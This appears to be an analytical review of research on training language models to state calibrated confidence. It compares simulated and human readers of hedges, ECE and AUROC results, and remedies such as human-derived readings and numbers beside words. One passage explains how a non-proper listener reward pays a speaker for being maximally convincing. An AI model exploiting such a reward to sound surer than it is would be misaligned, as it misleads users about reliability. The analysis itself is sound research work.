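| Speaker | Accuracy, Claude | ECE, Claude | Accuracy, people | ECE, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for correctness | 63.3% | 0.367 | 59.6% | 0.404 |
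| Trained on summaries only | 61.0% | 0.166 | 57.4% | 0.163 |
| Trained on summaries, then with the surrogate reader | 64.7% | 0.108 | 60.1% | 0.116 |

ECE fell from 0.404 to 0.116, but the first figure is the error rate of the speaker trained for correctness. That speaker never expressed doubt, so people took it to be 100% sure, and it was wrong 40.4% of the time. Adding "I'm 60% sure" to every paragraph would have brought its ECE close to zero, but readers would have been no better informed than Ines. The fully trained speaker's paragraphs conveyed a wide range of confidence levels, and the more confident ones were more often correct.

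Comparing the last two rows shows what the reader contributed. LACIE's human test lacked this comparison. ECE fell by 0.058 with Claude and by 0.047 with people, so about 80% of the gain carried over to people. If the two human figures are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the fall with people is roughly 0.01 to 0.09. The reader therefore probably helped people, but the first stage, which used no reader, accounts for more than four-fifths of the difference between the top and bottom rows.

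Some of that 0.047 may come from higher accuracy rather than wording. The reward also favors correct answers, and accuracy with human readers rose by 2.7 points. If the speaker was overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so the accuracy gain alone would have lowered ECE by 0.027. Results on other questions are clearer evidence that the wording changed. On science exam questions, accuracy rose by 2 points and ECE fell from 0.313 to 0.213. On biomedical questions, accuracy barely changed and ECE fell from 0.389 to 0.342. However, only Claude read those paragraphs, and both final ECE figures are much worse than the one for trivia.

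Refusals can't have inflated the results with Claude, though they may have inflated LACIE's, because the researchers counted any paragraph that didn't answer the question as wrong with 100% confidence, the harshest possible score.

### The human readers' task

The researchers selected the people in this test carefully. Of 117 crowd workers who took a short qualifying test, 32 gave the expected answers, and the researchers kept the 15 who did best on a second test of about an hour. Both tests used unambiguous examples. During the main task, five of the 15 began to disagree often with Claude, and the researchers removed them and their answers. Those five had done perfectly on the second test, so they may just have become careless. But whatever the reason, dropping readers because they disagree with the simulated reader makes transfer look better than it is.

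The task was also closer to transcription than to forecasting. Workers saw the question, the right answer and the paragraph, then reported how much confidence the paragraph conveyed in its top answer and marked whether that answer was right. The researchers asked them to read literally and gave them examples with numerical confidence, to avoid suggesting how to read verbal hedges. This was sensible, but the examples also taught workers to look for numbers.

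Neither Claude nor the workers were supposed to use their own knowledge. But Belem and colleagues found that models have trouble following such instructions, and Claude 2 has learned a lot of trivia. The workers could see the right answer. Such knowledge can affect how they read "I believe" much more than how they read "75%". A real user, who doesn't have the answer and hasn't been told to ignore what they know, might form a different belief from the same text.

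Claude and the workers agreed less about individual paragraphs than their similar ECE figures suggest:

| Speaker | Correlation, two people | Correlation, person and Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on summaries only | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Trained on summaries, then with the surrogate reader | 0.89 | 0.63 |

If a person's readings and Claude's have the same average and a standard deviation of 20 points, a correlation of 0.63 means that the two typically differ by about 17 points on the same paragraph. Two people with a correlation of 0.89 would differ by about 10. The correlations between people come from only about 50 paragraphs per speaker, but for the fully trained speaker the gap is too large to be due to chance. ECE can hide such disagreements because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out.

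Training with the surrogate reader also seems to have made people agree more with each other about the paragraphs, but no more with Claude. One would expect the opposite if the speaker had merely adapted to Claude's peculiarities, since that should have moved Claude's readings away from people's. Still, a correlation of 0.63 is surprisingly low for text that often contains explicit percentages.

### Percentages and hedges

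Band and colleagues write that the confidence statements relevant to the question were "usually numerical" and only occasionally verbal. They also argue that reading is not fundamentally hard, since a reader often only has to extract a list of answers and their percentages. Reading such a list doesn't require knowing how people interpret "probably". For example, when asked which classic book has a boy hiding in a barrel of apples, the trained speaker gave *Treasure Island* 75%, *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* 15%, and *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* and "another book" 5% each.

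The paper prints eight randomly chosen paragraphs that answer a question. Five attach percentages to the possible answers, and two of these favour a wrong answer. The other three use phrases such as "I believe" and "I am certain", and all three give the right answer. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the speaker used words mainly for confident answers and numbers for doubtful ones. If so, even the verbal part of the test provides little evidence about hedges that express serious doubt.

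Readers can disagree even when the speaker gives percentages. In a paragraph about what Hiram Percy Maxim invented for guns, the speaker gave the Maxim gun 50%, the machine gun 25% and the silencer (the right answer) 25%. The Maxim gun is a machine gun, so one reader may report 50% for the top answer and another 75%. Such cases could explain part of the low correlation between people and Claude, and verbal phrases such as "I believe" could explain more of it.

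The reported results don't separate paragraphs that give percentages from those that only hedge, so a large misreading of hedges could easily go unnoticed. Suppose a fifth of the paragraphs expressed confidence only in words, and people read those words 20 points lower than Claude did. That would change ECE by at most 0.04, which is less than the width of the confidence interval for people's ECE (0.091 to 0.145). The workers gave a confidence for every paragraph, so the researchers could report the two groups separately without recruiting anyone else.

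The researchers came closest to testing hedges when they had the speaker write short biographies of 500 people from Wikipedia. These contained more verbal hedges, and the researchers scored every claim instead of a single answer. Claude interpreted the hedges using a table of ten phrases from earlier human research, such as "possible" (30%) and "likely" (75%). But the printed biographies mostly use "I believe", "I am confident" and "I am uncertain whether", none of which is in the table, so Claude had to guess their values. ECE fell from 0.301 before the reader-based training to 0.266 after it. No people took part, so the gain holds for human readers only if they would interpret phrases like "I am confident" as Claude did.

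Band and colleagues acknowledge that many of the speaker's statements are fairly unambiguous, and they leave to future work how closely people and models agree on ambiguous ones. A developer could take their result as a reason to let models state percentages, since the gain was shown to carry over to people in that format. But OpenAI's Model Spec discourages percentages by default. A model that follows it would rely on verbal hedges, and whether the gain carries over to people with those remains untested.

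### Later work with and without a reader

Most later training methods leave out the reader, so they don't depend on how anyone reads a hedge. Like *Beyond Binary Rewards*, they work with a number that the model gives for its own confidence. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a version of the Brier score to the part of the output that contains this number. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) has the model attach a number to each claim in a long answer. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also calibrates a number that the model reports for its confidence.

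*Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) rewards a model with the same logarithmic rule that Band and colleagues used, but applies it to the confidence the model states for a report or a sentence, rather than to a simulated reader's forecast. The two rewards are nearly the same if the reader simply copies the percentage in a paragraph. A simulated reader adds something only when it has to infer the confidence, for example from hedges.

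Other recent methods do use a simulated reader, but with a different aim. In *Reliable Decision Making via Calibration Oriented Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024), a simulated user helps to train a separate model that predicts whether the user's decision will be right, and the speaker's wording stays as it was. *KnowledgeGain* (2026) optimises science news for how much better readers answer questions after reading it. *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025) trains a model to explain which of two images people would prefer. Part of its reward is the probability p that a listener gives to the correct image, counted only above one half:

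max(0, p − 0.5).

This is not a proper scoring rule. If the speaker has a 60% chance of being right, an explanation that brings the listener to 60% confidence scores 0.06 on average, while one that brings the listener to 100% scores 0.30. The speaker therefore scores best by being as convincing as possible whenever it is more likely right than wrong.

*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor that includes a human test. Its speaker, based on the open model Qwen 3.6, helps people tell whether a person or an AI model wrote a social media post. It gives hints, such as to look for neatly balanced phrases, but no verdict. The researchers first collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers who read posts with hints from other models. They then fitted a simulator that predicts how likely a person is to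 judge a post correctly after seeing the hints, and rewarded the speaker with the logarithm of that probability.

The formula resembles the one used by Band and colleagues, but its probability is the share of people who would decide correctly, not how sure any of them would be. The reward would be at its maximum if every reader chose the right verdict, even if each were only 51% sure of it. Because the reward uses a logarithm, maximizing it also may not maximize the accuracy of decisions. Suppose the speaker can tell only that a post has a 70% chance of being AI-written. The speaker's expected reward is highest if 70% of readers choose "AI", which makes 58% of decisions right on average. Hints that led every reader to choose "AI" would make 70% right. Shu and colleagues suggest that future work compare their reward with one that targets accuracy directly.

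In the final test, 693 new participants made 7,455 decisions with hints from one of four speakers. The accuracies are adjusted for differences between participants and between posts.

| Source of the speaker's reward | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simulator fitted to human decisions | 63.7% |
| Simulator fitted to a model's decisions | 55.1% |
| Correctness of the speaker's own verdict | 54.6% |
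| A model's preferences between hints | 51.0% |

The first two speakers differ only in whose decisions the simulator learned to predict, and that changed real people's results by more than 8 points. The second simulator predicted the model's decisions accurately, with an ECE of 0.02, compared with 0.04 for the first simulator's predictions of human decisions. But the model was a different kind of listener from the volunteers, judging 76.4% of posts correctly when they judged 51.3% correctly with the same kind of hints. It could presumably recognise AI writing without help, so its decisions contained little information about which hints people needed.

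Participants in these studies chose between two options and did not report how sure they were, so the results cannot replace a test of hedges. The model might also have helped people more with better instructions. The printed prompt contains an instruction to classify the post using the text and the hint, but none to answer as an ordinary reader would or to set aside the model's own skill at spotting AI writing.

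## How can a simulated listener be brought closer to human readers?

The most direct remedy is to build human readings into the listener. For phrases that people have rated, the average human reading would correct a listener that reads them too high or too low. To also reflect disagreement between readers, the listener needs the full distribution of human readings for each phrase.

### A phrase as a spread of readings

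In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024) represent each phrase by a beta distribution, a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The mean is α/(α + β), and a larger α + β makes the curve narrower. For example, "maybe" could be Beta(2, 2), which peaks at 50% and falls evenly on both sides. The researchers fitted the curves to a survey of 142 radiologists and to Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey, mostly of undergraduates.

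They also generalised ECE by dividing each answer among all the groups, according to how much of the phrase's curve lies in each, instead of putting it in a single group. Disagreement between readers then counts as error. Suppose a speaker says "maybe" before every answer and is right half the time. If every reader takes "maybe" as 50%, the ECE is 0. If readings follow Beta(2, 2), it is 0.19, because readings are on average 19 points from 50%.

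A reward based on such curves would steer a speaker away from phrases that readers interpret differently. But a beta distribution can't have two separate peaks in the middle of the scale. In the earlier example, readers took "possible" to mean either 5% or 50%, but the beta curve with the same mean and spread peaks at 27%, which no reader took it to mean. The average Brier score would still be right, since it depends only on the mean and spread, but a prediction of how many readers would accept the answer could be badly wrong. Sampling directly from the list of human answers would be safer.

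Wang and colleagues also use the curves to recommend changes of wording. For every pair of phrases, they calculate how much the ECE would change if the speaker replaced one with the other. An optimiser then searches for the best set of replacements. They tried this on 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports, treating the more detailed CT report as the truth. Radiologists were generally underconfident when they used phrases such as "possibly" and overconfident when they used "likely". For edema, a build-up of fluid, the optimiser replaced "present" and "likely" with "may", and this reduced the calibration error on reports not used to choose the replacements. No one has tested whether radiologists could follow such advice in practice.

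The results for language models depend on whose readings the researchers used. Each model answered questions and chose a phrase to express its confidence. The phrases and their curves came from the human survey in one condition and from GPT-4o in another. The table gives the generalised ECE.

| Speaker | Science questions, human list | Science questions, GPT-4o's list | TruthfulQA, human list | TruthfulQA, GPT-4o's list |
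|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.30 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that letting models rely on their own perception of the phrases is more effective. For users the opposite is true, because people don't have GPT-4o's table, and the errors in the "human list" columns are closer to what they would experience. The comparison also changes the phrases, their average readings and the width of the curves at once. Human ratings of GPT-4o's twelve phrases would show how much of the gap comes from the readings.

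### Rewriting answers with matched hedges

Replacing one phrase with another ignores the rest of the sentence. Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration, which Yeh and colleagues published in May 2026, rewrites the whole answer instead and needs no training of the speaker. It works like this:

1. The speaker answers a question 20 times, and a model groups the replies by meaning. The first reply in the largest group becomes the answer.
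2. A beta distribution represents confidence in that answer. In the version that worked best, α is the number of replies in the largest group and β is the number of other replies. If 14 of the 20 agree, the distribution is Beta(14, 6), with a mean of 70%.
3. A formula corrects the mean: new log-odds = w × old log-odds + b. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)), and w and b are constants fitted to questions with known answers. With w = 1 and b = −0.85, a mean of 70% becomes 50%. The sum α + β stays at 20, so the new distribution is Beta(10, 10).
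4. A program searches a table of hedges, each with its own beta distribution. It keeps the 30 with the closest means and then picks the five whose curves match best overall.
5. A small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, rewrites the answer with those five hedges as a guide.

The researchers tested this on five open models. Generalised ECE fell by 50% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, by 59% on SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension test, and by 45% on TruthfulQA. Prompting the models to hedge usually changed it little. AUROC improved less dramatically:

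| Question set | Original answers | Prompted to hedge | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Much of the fall in ECE therefore probably came from the answers sounding less sure overall. This is clearest in another version of the method, which takes its starting confidence from the original answer's wording. On SQuAD 2.0, that version cut ECE by 43% while AUROC stayed at chance (0.50 before and 0.49 after), so its readers would be better calibrated but no better at spotting wrong answers.

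The curve matching in step 4 is also flawed. The program looks for a hedge whose readings are as spread out as the curve, but in the best version the curve's width doesn't measure how much readers disagree, because α + β counts replies and is always 20. Among hedges with the right mean, the one that readers agree on most always gets the best Brier score, so the program should choose that one.

The larger problem is that the same models produced both the table and the results. Three small models rated sentences containing each hedge, up to 180 times per hedge, and also rated how confident the original and rewritten answers sounded. If all three rate a hedge differently from human readers, its value in the table is wrong, and the same error makes the rewritten answer look right. Their ratings of the rewritten answers had a correlation above 0.9 with the target confidence, but this mostly shows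 that the three models are consistent.

The method used human ratings only in the examples in the models' prompt. No person rated a rewritten answer, so the gains were shown only with simulated listeners. A simple improvement would be to replace the values in the table with human readings of the same hedges, and the other steps could stay the same.

### Translating between a speaker and a listener

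A table of averages, even one built from people's answers, is wrong for many individual readers. *Inter-personal Communication of Precise and Imprecise Subjective Probabilities* (Budescu and Karelitz, 2003) proposes converting a speaker's phrase into the one a particular listener would have used. Its four experiments involved 128 students, who mostly chose their own vocabularies of 5 to 11 phrases. The students rated how well each phrase fitted each of eleven probabilities from 0 to 1. These ratings give a curve for each person and phrase, like those from the spinner experiments.

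The simplest rule finds the peak of the speaker's curve and picks the listener's phrase with the nearest peak. Suppose Hana tells Piet that a train is "likely" to be late, and her curve for "likely" peaks at 70%. Piet's curves (invented, like Hana's) peak as follows:

| Piet's phrase | Peak | Distance from Hana's "likely" |
|---|---|---|
| "toss-up" | 50% | 20 points |
| "good chance" | 65% | 5 points |
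| "likely" | 85% | 15 points |
| "almost certain" | 95% | 25 points |

A translator would tell Piet that there is a "good chance" of a delay. His estimate would then be 5 points too low, instead of the 15 points too high it would have been if he had heard Hana's own word.

Measuring seven phrases this way takes 77 ratings, which is too many to ask of a new chatbot user. With a quicker method, the user would only have to put a few phrases in order. This method relies on the earlier finding that phrases with the same rank in two people's vocabularies have similar meanings. Karelitz and Budescu reported in 2004 that several conversion methods also work when the two vocabularies differ in size.

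These experiments used an unusually clean task, in which students judged the chance that a dart would hit the shaded part of a target. Everyone saw the same target, so differences in wording reflected differences in vocabulary. Budescu and Karelitz point out that translation can't reconcile people who disagree about the facts, such as anti-smoking activists and tobacco lobbyists who read the same study. Similarly, a chatbot user who already doubts an answer will still doubt it even if its wording is translated perfectly.

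Matching peaks can also lose what Teigen (2025) calls directionality. "A chance" draws attention to the possibility that something will happen, and "a doubt" to the possibility that it won't. A rule that compares only peaks could turn "some chance" into "doubtful". The probability would be the same, but the listener might act differently, as people did when a treatment was described as having "some possibility" of working rather than as "quite uncertain". Budescu and Karelitz also describe a rule that measures the area between the whole curves. It should preserve direction better, because a phrase's direction is closely related to the shape of its curve. A simulated listener that returns a single probability can't detect the difference.

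### Official scales and numbers beside words

Another remedy is to limit the speaker to a few phrases that most people interpret similarly. The literature review *Verbal uncertainty expressions* concludes that such phrases exist and that a small, carefully chosen vocabulary can make communication precise.

Limiting a speaker to a short list of phrases loses little detail. Suppose a speaker has five phrases that readers take as 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90%, and its chances of being right are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Rounding each chance to the nearest phrase adds 0.2²/12, or about 0.003, to the Brier score, while disagreement about the single word "unlikely" adds 0.043. A short list also gives a simulated listener fewer phrases to misread and makes it practical for researchers to collect human readings for all of them.

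Giving the phrases official definitions is less effective than one might hope. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, defines "likely" as a chance above 66% and "unlikely" as one below 33%. In the experiments by Budescu and colleagues with sentences from its reports, readers on average took "likely" to mean 54% and "unlikely" to mean 44%, both outside the official ranges. When researchers later derived ranges from readers' own judgments, one method produced a range of 45 to 65% for "likely", which doesn't overlap with the official range, and 65 to 100% for "very likely", where the official range starts at 90%.

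Official scales also differ. In NATO's standard for intelligence reports, "likely" means a chance of 60 to 90%. A 62% chance is therefore "likely" in a NATO report but "about as likely as not" in a climate report.

Readers don't always look at a table of definitions, even when they have one, so Budescu and colleagues put the range in the sentence itself, as in "likely (more than 66%)". Readers then distinguished the terms better and came closer to the official meanings. The group found the same improvement in a 2014 study covering 24 countries. A chatbot could similarly write "probably (about 70%)", which should bring simulated and human listeners closer together because neither would have to guess what "probably" means.

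There are reasonable objections to numbers:

- They can look more exact than the evidence behind them. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the probability that its answer was right, the ECE was 0.18 on science questions and 0.52 on TruthfulQA. Rescaling the numbers brought both figures down to 0.11, so a developer would need to correct a model's numbers before showing them to users.
- People don't all use numbers alike. In the dart experiments, half of the students pulled their estimates towards 50%, about a third were almost perfectly calibrated, and 15% made their estimates too extreme. One who shrank the log-odds by 30%, well within the observed range, would call a 90% chance 82%.
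- According to Budescu and Karelitz, most people prefer precise numbers for repeatable events, such as throws of a dart, but vaguer terms for single events about which their knowledge is limited. Most questions to a chatbot are of the second type.
- It is unclear whether numbers improve decisions. Some experiments found that people decided better with numbers, others that they decided better with phrases, and others found little difference.

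None of these objections is a strong reason not to show a corrected number next to a phrase. The phrase keeps the direction and the informal tone, and the number limits how differently readers can interpret it. This remedy has the best evidence from human readers, although that evidence comes from official reports rather than chatbots. But it would go against OpenAI's default of using words over percentages.

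### Training against several listeners

A speaker trained against one listener can exploit that listener's peculiarities. If it is trained against a pool of listeners, it does best by choosing wording that works on all of them, because disagreement within the pool worsens the average Brier score just as disagreement between people does.

But a pool can't remove errors that its members share. Suppose every listener reads 10 points too high and also has an error of its own, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average reading would typically be off by 14 points with one listener and by 11 with four, and adding more listeners would never bring it below 10. A pool of all 19 models that Petridis and colleagues tested would still read "possible" 14 points higher than people do.

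A better pool would consist of simulated people. For each reply, the program could draw one person's set of readings at random and score the reply as that person would read it. Budescu and Karelitz's curves have the right form for this, and Kucharski's quiz has far more participants. To score sentences that go beyond the surveyed phrases, the program would need a model such as the mapper trained on human ratings. The experiment by Shu and colleagues suggests that matching the simulation to human readers could help, since people judged posts more accurately when the speaker's reward came from a simulator fitted to human decisions.

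No one seems to have tested training against a pool of listeners for confidence wording. LACIE and the method of Band and colleagues each used one listener at a time, while Yeh and colleagues used three models only to build their table and score the answers. The closest evidence comes from Sivakumaran and colleagues' work on reasoning, where a varied pool produced larger gains than a single listener.

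### A human check for a trained speaker

Whichever remedy a developer chooses, only people can show whether it worked. A good test would avoid the weaknesses of the human tests of LACIE and of Band and colleagues' speaker, and it need not be expensive:

1. Three speakers answer the same 1,000 questions: the original model, a version trained only to be correct, and the version trained with the simulated listener.
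2. Five people judge each reply, and nobody sees two replies to the same question. Before seeing the reply, they try to answer the question themselves, and the researchers leave out the judgments of anyone who gets it right. Participants then give the chance, from 0 to 100%, that the reply is right.
3. The instructions contain no examples of how to read a hedge. Attention checks test something else, such as whether participants can enter a given number, so that they don't exclude people who read hedges unusually.
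4. At least two simulated listeners judge the same replies. They come from model families that played no part in training the speaker or in choosing its final version.

This makes 15,000 human judgments, which would cost about $2,600 at the rate Steyvers and colleagues paid. If about half of the replies are correct, the 95% margin of error for a difference in AUROC between two speakers would be roughly 0.05. A gain as large as LACIE's, from 0.54 to 0.70, would far exceed that margin.

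The researchers should calculate ECE from individual judgments, because averaging the five judgments of each reply first would hide disagreement between readers. They should also report results separately for refusals, replies with percentages and replies with only verbal hedges. To distinguish better wording from better answers, they could compare the speakers on questions where all three gave the same answer.

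ECE and AUROC need separate reporting because they can point in opposite directions. Tao and colleagues report both, and on SimpleQA the ordinary answers of GPT-5 mini had a fairly good AUROC of 0.76 but a very poor ECE of 0.48. Their treatment of refusals contributes to such gaps, since they count a refusal as zero confidence for AUROC and leave it out of ECE. Reported separately, the two measures also help to locate a fault:

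| Result with people | Likely explanation | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC rises but ECE does not fall | People rank the replies correctly but read the phrases at a different level | Replace the listener's values with human readings |
| ECE falls but AUROC does not rise | The speaker only sounds less sure overall | Give the speaker a better signal of when it is wrong |
| New simulated listeners improve but people do not | The models share a misreading | Build the listener pool from human data |
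| The speaker trained only for correctness does as well | The simulated listener added nothing | Leave the listener out, or rebuild it |
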